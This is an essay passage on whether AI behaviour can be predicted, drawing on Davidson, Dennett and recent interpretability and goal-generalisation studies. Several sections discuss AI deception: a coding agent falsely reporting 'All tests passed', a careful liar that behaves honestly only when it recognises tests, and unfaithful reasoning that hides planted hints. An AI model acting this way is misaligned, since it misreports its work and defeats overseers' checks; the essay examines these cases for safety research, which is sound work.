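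Another test concerned temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model writes a sentence and judges whether its temperature was high or low. Other models, and the same model asked separately, then judge the temperature from the prompt and the sentence alone. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model that had just written the sentence was no more accurate than the models that saw only the text, and its answers followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting. This failure is not very surprising, because the software applies the temperature outside the network, so the network can only infer it from the text.

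More recent results are partly favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much models' explanations of their own behaviour helped other models to predict it. These explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. But a model resembles itself more than it resembles any model from another family, so similarity might explain this advantage too.

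*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly selected preferences, then asked them in a separate conversation how much each factor counted. The models could not work this out from common sense or from watching their own choices, and without the training they could not guess the answers. The trained models gave accurate reports, but these may come from a fact about their preferences that they learned in training, rather than from observing how they decide. People can similarly know that they are impatient without noticing it at the time.

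*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It also describes tests in which models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt, but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes separating real self-observation from plausible guessing by checking whether a model's report about a decision shares computational structure with the decision.

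In the comparisons with outside predictors, the outsiders saw only prompts and outputs. Someone with full access can run a copy of the model on the hypothetical prompt. Any advantage a model has in predicting itself is therefore an advantage over predictors that lack full knowledge of its mechanism.

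## Actions, reasons and the absence of strict laws

Someone who runs an exact copy of a language model on a known prompt can find out which tokens it will produce, but they still have to judge whether those tokens amount to an honest report, a mistake or a lie. Similarly, predicting how a person's arm will move is not enough to predict what action the person will perform. Some philosophers think no strict law connects the movement to the action.

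### One movement, several actions

In *Intention*, Anscombe describes a man pumping water into the tank of a house from a source that somebody has poisoned. He moves his arm up and down, works the pump, supplies the house with water and poisons the people who live there. Anscombe held that these are one action under four descriptions.

Suppose a man supplies people with poisoned water. If he knows about the poison and wants them dead, he poisons them intentionally. If he doesn't know about it, he intentionally supplies them with water but does not intentionally poison them, although his arm may move in exactly the same way. An observer has to know what is in the water to predict the poisoning, and must also know what the man believes and wants in order to predict whether it will be intentional.

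In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, Davidson (2001) describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but he had no reason for alerting the prowler. A reason therefore explains an action under some descriptions but not others.

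Laplace's intellect would know what is in the water and the state of every cell in the pumping man's brain, but its data would not include his beliefs and wishes under those names. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a peg and a board to illustrate how a complete list of details can hide the fact that matters. The board has a round hole one inch across and a one-inch square hole, and the peg is a cube with 15/16-inch sides. A physicist who knew the position of every atom and the forces between them could calculate all the paths the peg might take, and would find that some lead through the square hole and none through the round one.

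The physicist's prediction would be right, but the reason for it is much simpler. The peg and the board are rigid, and the peg is slightly narrower than the square hole. Its diagonal,

15/16 × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches,

is too long for the round one. Someone who knows this can predict what will happen with a peg of wood, steel or ice, whereas the physicist would need a new calculation for each material. Putnam thought the calculation was a very poor explanation, if it was one at all.

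The peg is easy to predict because a simple rule gives its width from the positions of its atoms. Nobody has a similar rule for working out a person's intentions from the states of their brain cells.

### Whether reasons are causes

In the 1950s and 1960s many philosophers thought that nobody should look for such a rule, because explaining an action by its reasons has nothing to do with finding its causes. Botting (2017), in *The Logic of Intending and Predicting*, examines their main argument, known as the logical connection argument, which A. I. Melden and Georg Henrik von Wright defended:

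1. A cause and its effect must be logically independent of each other, as David Hume held.
2. An intention to run is not logically independent of running. It counts as that intention only because running would fulfil it. If somebody has every opportunity to run and does not, we conclude that they did not really intend to.
3. Therefore the intention does not cause the running.

Melden added that if all we can say about the intention is that it can produce running, then by citing it we say only that the cause of running caused running. Von Wright objected that the action is the only evidence for the intention, so nobody could test a law connecting them. If they are right, a neuroscientist who knows every cause of a movement has learned nothing about why the person acted.

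In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson replied that the argument confuses events with descriptions of events. If a spark caused a fire, we can describe the spark as "the cause of the fire". The sentence "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the spark still caused the fire. Botting similarly separates the content of an intention from the event of having it. The content is logically connected to running as a kind of action, and the event causes one particular run. The objection about evidence is also weak, because people often say what they intend to do before they do it.

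Davidson's argument that reasons are causes starts from what it means to act "because" of a reason. Suppose a man poisons Charles, who is ill. He wants to spare Charles pain, and he also wants Charles out of the way. Either wish would make sense of the poisoning, but he may have acted on only one. Davidson saw no good way to explain what makes that wish his reason for acting, except that it caused the action. Which wish he acts on also matters for prediction. If a doctor arrives with a cure for the pain, a man acting out of pity will stop, but a man who wants Charles gone may not.

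A movement can have the right cause and still not be an intentional action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* retells Davidson's example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. It occurs to the climber that he would be safer without the extra weight. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip, and the other man falls. The climber's wish caused the movement that would fulfil it, yet he did not drop the man intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify how a wish has to cause a movement for the movement to count as an action.

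### Three principles that seem to conflict

If reasons cause actions, it is natural to expect laws that lead from reasons to actions, which a predictor could use. Davidson denied that any of these laws are strict. A strict law has no exceptions or, if chance plays a part, at least takes account of everything that could make a difference. In "Mental Events" (1970) he defended three principles:

- Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them. For example, if somebody sank the battleship *Bismarck*, that person's decisions helped to cause the sinking.
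- Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events.
- There are no strict laws that would let anyone predict or explain mental events.

These principles seem inconsistent. If a decision helped to sink the ship, a strict law must cover the decision and the sinking, and this would apparently be a strict law about a mental event. Davidson resolves this by arguing that a law covers events only under certain descriptions. In his 1963 paper he had imagined a hurricane, reported on page 5 of one newspaper, causing a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another. Nobody would look for a law relating events reported on page 5 to events reported on page 13. Even "hurricane" and "catastrophe" are too vague for a law that predicts the damage precisely. Such a law would have to use the terms of physics.

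In the same way, a strict law covers the decision and the sinking, but only under physical descriptions. The decision must therefore have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event is also a physical event, and it is anomalous, or lawless, because no strict law covers these events under mental descriptions.

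Davidson compared the mental with truth in a formal language. Each true sentence of the language has a spelling that identifies it. But Alfred Tarski proved that if the language is consistent and can express enough mathematics, none of its own formulas picks out all its true sentences and no others. Similarly, a physical description might pick out each particular decision even if no law states in physical terms what makes something a decision. Davidson warned against taking the comparison too far, because he had no proof like Tarski's.

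### From rationality to the absence of strict laws

Davidson based his denial of strict laws on how people ascribe beliefs. A psychologist might try to define the belief that there is life on Mars purely in terms of behaviour, by proposing that a man has this belief if he makes the sound "yes" whenever he hears the sound "Is there life on Mars?" This works only if the man understands English and means his "yes" as an honest answer. Davidson thinks that however many such conditions the psychologist adds, the definition will always need another one that mentions a mental state.

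He compared ascribing beliefs with measuring length. If x is longer than y and y is longer than z, then x is longer than z:

L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z).

Suppose somebody measures three rods and finds that a is longer than b, b is longer than c, and c is longer than a. We would blame the method of measurement, or conclude that the rods had changed length. We would keep the rule that if a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c, because "longer" would make little sense without it. Davidson thought that ascribing beliefs also depends on rules we cannot give up, which are rules of rationality. An interpreter has grounds for ascribing beliefs to a person only if the interpreter finds those beliefs mostly consistent and the person's actions mostly sensible in the light of them.

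To see how this might rule out a strict law, suppose neuroscientists propose that people are in brain state B if and only if they believe it will rain. They then find a woman in state B who hangs out her washing, leaves her umbrella at home and bets on a dry day. The proposed law implies that she expects rain, but her behaviour suggests that she does not. On Davidson's view, she does not expect rain, because a state counts as a belief only through its place in the overall pattern of what a person thinks and does. The demand for rationality can therefore always override the proposed law. Physicists face no such demand when they describe physical states.

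"Psychology as Philosophy" (1974) emphasises this demand even more. Davidson also connects the absence of strict laws with the problem of the climber there. If we could state exactly when beliefs and wishes cause an action in the right way, we would have a serious law for predicting actions from them, and he thought no such law exists.

Davidson himself had looked for precise theories of choice, and in the 1950s he ran experiments to test theories of rational choice. In these theories, preferences should follow the same rule as lengths, so someone who prefers a to b and b to c should prefer a to c. He had people make the same choices in several sessions, without reward or correction in between, and they broke this rule less and less often. Merely making choices had changed their later choices, so a theory that gave each person a fixed set of preferences could not accurately predict what they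 would choose.

Davidson admitted that he had no proof that strict laws linking the mental and the physical are impossible, and philosophers have not agreed on a version of his argument that works. The rules for measuring length also tie each measurement to many others, yet there can be strict laws about length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* discusses the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's attempt to strengthen the argument. Kim starts from norms of rationality, which he takes to hold necessarily. One such norm is that someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, should also believe q. Kim argues that if strict laws tied each of these beliefs to a brain state, the norm would follow from laws about the brain, which could have been different. But laws about the brain would imply only what people do believe, and people often fail to believe what they should.

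### What a complete predictor would lack

Even if Davidson is right, people may still be able to predict actions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that most sciences use laws with exceptions. For example, a winding river wears away its outer bank if nothing interferes. This law fails if the river freezes or somebody lines the bank with concrete, but geologists can still use it to make good predictions. Davidson agreed that psychology has laws of this sort.

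Fodor's reply is convincing for most everyday purposes. It is less helpful to somebody who wants to know that a system will never do a certain thing. If a psychological law about an AI agent holds in 99.9 per cent of cases, it will fail about 1,000 times over a million tasks, and those failures may be the cases that matter most.

Another objection concerns Davidson's claim that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that two events cannot differ mentally unless they also differ physically. If this is true, each complete physical state fixes a mental state, which suggests rules such as "whenever P₁, then M" and "whenever P₂, then M". A predictor who knew all the physical facts would then need only these rules to work out the mental ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is hard to see how such rules differ from the strict laws that Davidson rejected. In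 one place he suggested that the rules also have exceptions, which would make his position consistent but leave it unclear how firmly the physical facts fix the mental ones.

Davidson also accepted that some physical description might happen to fit exactly the events that have a certain mental property, but he argued that nobody could reasonably trust it to be more than roughly true. The translation might therefore exist, but only as an endless list of physical states. To write or check the list, somebody would have to judge whether the person in each state believed that it would rain, and the translation was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

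Kim questioned whether mental properties cause anything on Davidson's view. Suppose an event has a mental property M and a physical property P, and only P appears in a strict law that connects the event with its effect. M then seems to play no part in causing the effect. The philosopher Ted Honderich compared M to the colour of green French pears on a grocer's scale. The scale reads one pound because of the pears' weight, not because they are green or French.

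Davidson answered that events cause other events, and that it makes no sense to say they do so "as" having one property rather than another. This is hard to accept, because it is sensible to ask which property of the pears moved the scale. His better reply was that mental and physical properties explain different things. Facts about a woman's nerves and muscles explain why her hand went up, but to understand why she waved we need to know that she wanted to greet a friend. In any case, Kim's problem is about explanation. A predictor can still use a property that causes nothing, just as forecasters use a barometer reading that does not cause the storm.

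Davidson's argument therefore allows actions to be predicted one at a time. A powerful predictor could calculate everything that will happen around the pump, including what the man will say to his friends that evening. It could then interpret these events as a detective would interpret a film of them. Its interpretation might be uncertain, but no more so than an interpretation of the same events after they had happened.

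General predictions, such as "He will never poison anyone", are more difficult. A person can poison someone by pumping, cooking, giving an injection or making many other movements that may have nothing physical in common. A predictor who used only physical terms could not say what to look for, let alone prove that he will never do it.

### Will this model deceive?

The same difficulty arises for language models. Suppose a coding agent writes to its user, "All tests passed." The message may be true, the agent may have misread the results, the user may have asked for a sample message to put in a manual, or the agent may have registered the failures and reported success anyway. The tokens are the same in all four cases, but only in the last could the agent be deceiving its user.

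A circuit diagram could show which components made the word "passed" more likely, but researchers also need a criterion for deception to decide whether the message is deceptive. A demanding criterion might require that the agent represents the tests as failed, that it aims to make the user believe they passed, and that this aim produces the message in the right way, unlike the climber's wish. A looser one might count any false statement of a kind that training rewarded because it misled people. The same network could deceive often by the looser criterion and never by the demanding one, so two teams with the same data could make opposite forecasts and both be right. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers need to keep working with philosophers to clarify their concepts, and "deceive" is a good example of a concept that needs this work.

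### Reading attitudes from the inside

The demanding criterion mentions beliefs and aims, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to read such attitudes from a system's internals. Finding concepts is not enough, since a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the attitude, because a model that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal.

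Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought logger", a program that takes a description of a system's computations and lists the system's attitudes as they change. For a chess-playing system, the log might record the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers traces the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how somebody who knew all the physical facts about a man, Karl, could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Davidson had posed a similar problem the year before, but his interpreter knew only facts about behaviour. For a neural network, researchers have nearly all the computational facts but lack a theory of which states count as which attitudes. Philosophers call such a theory psychosemantics, and Chalmers admits that nobody has anything close to a complete one.

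Most existing theories of what an internal state represents appeal to the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. If a unit in a network becomes active whenever a picture shows a cat, it carries information about cats. If the system starts to talk about cats when researchers increase the unit's activity, the system uses the unit in a way that suggests the unit represents cats. Neither test identifies an attitude, such as a belief or a goal, by itself. Chalmers mentions a feature that is active when a language model flatters its user, which does not show that the model has the goal of flattering, or even the concept of flattery. A feature labelled "deception" needs the same caution, since it might be active because the model is reading a spy novel.

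On many theories, what a state represents also depends on the system's surroundings. Putnam imagined a planet where a different liquid looks and behaves like water. People there would have beliefs about that liquid, even if their brains worked exactly like ours. If this applies to AI, complete knowledge of the weights and activations would not be enough to work out everything a model believes. A thought logger would also need facts about the model's environment, or it could record only vaguer contents such as "the clear liquid around here".

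Chalmers accepts that describing a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than describing its attitudes. But describing its attitudes can explain why the system acted, and can reveal similarities between cases that look unrelated in the algorithm, much as width can reveal what pegs of different materials have in common.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers can identify attitudes from internals without studying behaviour in many contexts. They mainly criticise other attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions in models, but their argument also applies to Chalmers's proposal. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and plan the defence around this without believing it. Beliefs and acceptances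 both guide behaviour and have to fit with other states, so a probe that detects what a model treats as true may not tell them apart. Researchers have to change the circumstances to distinguish them. A belief should respond to new evidence but not to what is at stake, whereas an acceptance may change as soon as it stops being useful.

This distinction matters for deception, because a model that makes a false statement while playing a role may have accepted it for the purposes of the role, which is different from lying. A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect what most experts believe. One such probe, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on statements that contained a negation.

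Friedman and Duede recommend testing models with different prompts, instructions, tools and earlier conversations. They describe a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about such a question, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Researchers could measure these shifts without deciding whether the models really have beliefs. But Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they do not want researchers to stop studying models' internals.

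The two proposals are compatible. Researchers who have the weights can run a model in any context they can construct, so a thought logger could also use behavioural evidence. Friedman and Duede are right that researchers should check a reading of the internals against behaviour before they trust it. Chalmers makes the related point that researchers can train a probe only if they already know the right answers for some cases. If a network has learned Othello, they can check a probe's output against the board. They have no such record of a model's goals, and its behaviour is usually the best evidence available.

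Behaviour is not enough to tell a careful liar from an honest model either, because a model that recognises tests may behave honestly in every context researchers can construct. They would have to examine the model's network. They could develop a method on models whose lies they can confirm, but they would then have to assume that the careful liar's network represents what it is hiding in a similar way.

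## Predicting an agent from its beliefs and goals

Researchers may have to examine a model's network to find out whether it is a careful liar, but people routinely predict one another without knowing anything about each other's neurons. If a friend has promised to bring wine to dinner, we expect them to bring it. We can predict some machines in the same way.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

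The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named this method the intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he compared it with two other ways of predicting a chess computer's next move.

A chess computer's opponent who takes the physical stance starts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, and traces every electrical signal until the machine prints its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would take an absurd amount of labour. The design stance takes less work, since the opponent reads the program, assumes that every part does its job, and follows the instructions to the next move. From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores the wiring and the program, treats the machine as a rational player with the goal of checkmate and information about where the pieces are, and predicts the move that would best serve that goal.

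These shortcuts can give wrong predictions. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, but this prediction from the design stance fails if the clock is broken. An intentional prediction fails if the program has a weakness that makes it choose a bad move. Dennett still thought intentional prediction was the best method against the strongest programs of 1971, because they had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code.

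A predictor can attribute beliefs and desires to a system without looking inside it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, recommends assuming that the system believes the truths that matter to it and that it has had a chance to learn, and that it wants what is good for it. On these assumptions, a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese. If it goes to the cat instead, we first suspect that it did not see the cat, and only later that it is behaving irrationally.

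The intentional stance gives us new information about what a chess computer will do. We can usually use it to rule out about 90 per cent of the legal moves, leaving about three out of 30. The method may still seem too easy, because it also works for a lectern, which does what it would do if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay where it was, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

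### The Martians and the telephone call

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested an objection. Suppose Martians were such good physicists that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would not need the intentional stance, so perhaps beliefs and desires are only an aid for less capable observers.

Dennett replied that the Martians could correctly predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, and still miss a real pattern in those events. They would miss it if they didn't see that he could have placed the order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market.

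In another scene, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will follow a telephone call to Mrs Gardner's kitchen. The human hears her ask whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and then ask for a bottle of wine. He predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of intervening events, such as the car slowing at a crossing and avoiding a collision. The human does none of these calculations, so his success would look like magic to a Martian who knows nothing of beliefs and desires.

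The case shows that someone can predict every physical event correctly and still miss a pattern that makes some of those events easy to predict, but it doesn't show that physics leaves the pattern out. The Martians could calculate thousands of variations, with different traffic and shops, and find that nearly all of them end with wine at the Gardners' house. They would then need a short description of what these variations have in common, and people use "the caller wants to bring wine home". Dennett also admits a flaw in the story. A Martian who bets against a human already treats the human as someone with beliefs, so it is odd that he does not treat Mrs Gardner the same way.

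### Real patterns and the choice between them

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, even if nobody has found that description. In his example, a picture is made of 900 black or white dots, so listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars on white, a much shorter description is enough: ten black, ten white, and so on. If nine dots have the wrong colour, listing these exceptions adds about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900. If half the dots are wrong at random, mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description.

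He then applied the test to a world with a completely known mechanism, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It is a grid of cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Nothing is hidden or random. Yet mathematicians have proved that moving shapes in the grid can form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess against itself. One such design would take about ten trillion cells.

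An observer who knows only the rule can predict this machine's behaviour perfectly by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knows that it is playing chess, and which shapes stand for which moves, can instead predict White's move by working out the best one. This takes far less calculation but is less reliable, because the program may play badly, or a stray shape may drift in and damage the machine. Davidson held that all generalisations about the mind have exceptions, and predictions from goals have them too.

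Dennett partly accepts the objection that such patterns depend on who is looking. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each attribute a different set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both sets predict her behaviour well, but their predictions sometimes differ, even about whether she will take her own life. Brown and Jones are each right in some of these cases, and neither can find a way to improve. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact makes one set Ella's real beliefs and desires, and that choosing between them would be "up to the observer".

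This concession is less damaging than it may seem, because how often each set of beliefs predicts Ella correctly does not depend on the observer, and most possible sets would predict her badly. But it matters a great deal to anyone worried about one rare and serious act, because two interpretations with equally good records may give different predictions about that act. Dennett allows that enough detail about what was happening inside Ella might have settled the question in advance, but Brown and Jones could have used such detail only by switching from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance.

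### Knowing the result without the moves

The intentional stance is sometimes more useful for predicting the outcome of a process than the steps that lead to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, gives two examples in *Belief in Intelligence*. He cannot predict the moves the world champion Garry Kasparov will make against an ordinary grandmaster, but he confidently expects Kasparov to win. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict the turns, but he knows the car will end up at the airport.

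Chess ratings put a number on this kind of confidence. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The ratings come entirely from past results, so the forecast requires no knowledge of how either player thinks.

Someone who has a chess program's code is in the opposite situation. They can compute its exact reply in any position, but to compute the result of the game, they also need the opponent's moves and have to play on to the end. They might predict the result sooner if they noticed that the program searches further ahead than its opponent can. They would then be predicting from the program's goal and skill, as Yudkowsky does with Kasparov.

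A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that such predictions are not unique to intelligence. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps a room at about 20 degrees, even though its switching depends on weather that nobody can foresee. The objection is correct, and it helps explain why the predictions work. Kasparov, the driver and the thermostat all correct for disturbances and reach the same result, so the predictor does not need to know the disturbances. The prediction fails if a disturbance is too strong for the system to correct, such as an open window in a very cold winter or an opponent as good as Kasparov.

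Another commenter pointed out that knowing the odds of each move is not enough to predict the result. Suppose an observer who knows little about chess gives each of the 20 legal first moves a probability of 5 per cent, and is just as ignorant later in the game. The observer would give the same odds for a player who moves at random, and that player would lose. To predict the result, the observer has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

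### How far behaviour narrows down the next decision

Dennett and Yudkowsky do not calculate how much an observer can infer from past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, do this for an idealised agent. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a world model, which is a set of cause-and-effect rules that give the probability of every outcome after every decision. It always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model, where the utility, Y, lies between 0 and 1. They also assume that the model is accurate about the environment the agent trained in:

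P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d.

Here V stands for all the variables, P_d for their real probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for their probabilities in the agent's model. Bellot and colleagues assume that P_d and P̂_d are equal, and call this assumption grounding. An observer who has watched the agent try every decision can therefore estimate both. But the observer does not know the rules that produce these probabilities, and different rules can produce the same probabilities.

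Now suppose somebody changes the environment by forcing a variable Z to take the value z. The observer can rule out a decision d* if every world model that fits the record ranks some other decision above it. The main theorem says when this is possible. Let c be the information the agent has when it decides. For decision d, let p₁ be the probability in training that c and z occur together, q₁ the probability that Z does not have the value z, and m₁ the average utility when c and z do occur together. Let p₂, q₂ and m₂ be the same quantities for d*. The observer can rule out at least one decision if and only if some pair of decisions d and d* satisfies

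m₁p₁ / (p₁ + q₁) > (m₂p₂ + q₂) / (p₂ + q₂).

The first fraction is the lowest utility that a model consistent with the record can predict for d, and the second is the highest that one can predict for d*. If even the lowest value for d is above the highest value for d*, the agent will not choose d*. The record does not show what forcing Z would have done in the cases that q₁ and q₂ count, where Z had some other value, so the theorem assumes the worst outcome for d and the best for d*. If the agent has no special information and Y is always 0 or 1, the condition becomes much simpler:

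P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d\*(z, Y = 0) > 1.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient recovers, and Z is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is in a certain range. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table gives two world models that match on everything in the training data but differ on these new patients. Each pair of answers shows whether the patient recovers with treatment 0 and with treatment 1.

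| Type | Z in training | In training, both models | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |

According to model A, treatment 1 will cure 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 only 20 per cent. According to model B, treatment 1 will cure 40 per cent and treatment 0 80 per cent. An AI with model A will choose treatment 1 and one with model B will choose treatment 0, even though nothing in their past behaviour distinguishes them.

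The theorem gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 as the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 in the AI's model, and 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 as the lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1. Without any data, the first figure could have been as low as −1, so the record narrows the range but does not rule out either treatment. The result would be different if most patients already had Z = 1. Suppose that 80 per cent of all training patients had Z = 1 and recovered with treatment 1, while 50 per cent had Z = 1 and did not recover with treatment 0. Because 0.8 + 0.5 is greater than 1, the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose treatment 0.

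Data from several environments can narrow the range further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. These limits apply to an observer who has only the record of the AI's behaviour. Someone with the AI's weights could also run it on a description of a patient who takes the second drug, but that would predict its decision only in that case.

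### Goals that fit the same record

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something only related to recovery, such as its own idea of health. If at least 90 per cent of recovered patients are healthy by that standard, their bounds for the two treatments weaken from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both bounds fall to −1, and the record doesn't help to predict the decision.

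Training can easily produce this kind of uncertainty. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes simulated mice that are rewarded for reaching cheese. In most of the training mazes the cheese is in a corner, so a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to be in the corner behave the same way. When researchers move the cheese, some mice still run skilfully to the empty corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An observer who assumed that the mice wanted cheese would have correctly predicted every run in the mazes with cheese in the corner.

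Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents have stable preferences in situations that their training left open. They trained 108 agents to find an object with a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents were then trained again on a different object. Brown and Young put each agent in new mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they scored every object with a version of the method behind chess ratings, and used the scores to predict the results for pairs they had held back. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would more often reach first in about 90 per cent of those pairs.

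These preferences are a real pattern by Dennett's test, because 24 scores can replace 276 separate measurements. But someone who knew only the agent's latest goal would not have guessed them. The agents usually cared more about shape than colour, and they often kept goals from the first round of training after the second. Reversing the two rounds could greatly change an agent's preferences. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the agents' training history, without using their weights, through a simple model of how training shapes preferences. Predictions based on an agent's goals can also go out of date, because further training may change the goals without completely removing the old ones.

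Agents also fail to act rationally on the goals they have. Dennett says that nobody is perfectly rational or remembers everything, and that people who deceive themselves may have no definite set of beliefs for a predictor to find. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a map of a grid and told it to move to a goal square. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who knew only the goal in the prompt would not have predicted these moves.

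### Whether internals can settle the goal

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that when several goals fit an agent's behaviour, researchers will not find further evidence in its network, because networks do not encode goals directly and many different networks can serve the same goal. Its experiment trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

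This is weak evidence that the information is missing, since another method might find it. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the language model Claude received only the weights of networks trained to play Atari games and a description of their inputs and actions. It named the right game for three of the four networks by finding which parts of the game's memory had unusually large weights and which actions the network distinguished between, then recalling which game these would fit. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a model correctly read from the weights of small networks how they would respond to 15 different histories of an opponent's moves, in 34 of 36 attempts. But knowing which game a network plays, or how it responds to 15 histories, does not tell us which of two goals it would pursue when they conflict.

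Arghal and colleagues made the most thorough recent attempt to use internal evidence about an agent's goals. They trained probes to reconstruct a model's map of the grid it was moving through from its activations. The reconstructed maps were blurred but usually put the model and the goal square near their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. These mistakes may therefore come from a wrong belief about the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal, which behaviour alone could not have shown.

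But part of that figure may be luck. If the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, two of the four moves are correct, so a random move has an even chance of looking sensible on a wrong map. Overall, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the reconstructed one, so an observer who assumed that the model knew where everything was would have predicted its moves slightly better than one who used the probes. Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they reduced each blurred map to a single position for the model and one for the goal.

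They also tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing its activations with activations from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing one layer's activations at the positions where they had read the map did not work. The probabilities of the model's moves changed only when they replaced every layer's activations at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the one just before the answer. So the probes may have read information that the model does not use in that form to choose a move. Other probes predicted the model's next move from its activations just before it answered, and were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Predictions of longer plans were much less accurate.

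In tests on language models with deliberately hidden behaviours, *AuditBench* (2026) likewise found that tools with access to activations helped with some models but did worse than the best tools that used only behaviour.

Arghal and colleagues gave their model its goal in the prompt, so their experiment could not show whether researchers can use a model's internals to tell which of two goals it has when both fit its past behaviour. The simulated mice would make a better test. Researchers would have to infer from a mouse's network whether it was seeking the cheese or the corner, and commit to an answer before putting it in a maze where the cheese was away from the corner.

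## Experiments that forecast models from their internals

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had learned to classify strings of brackets. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, they used each network's internals to forecast which of two rules it would apply to new strings, a test much like the one suggested for the simulated mice.

### Two rules that fit the same brackets

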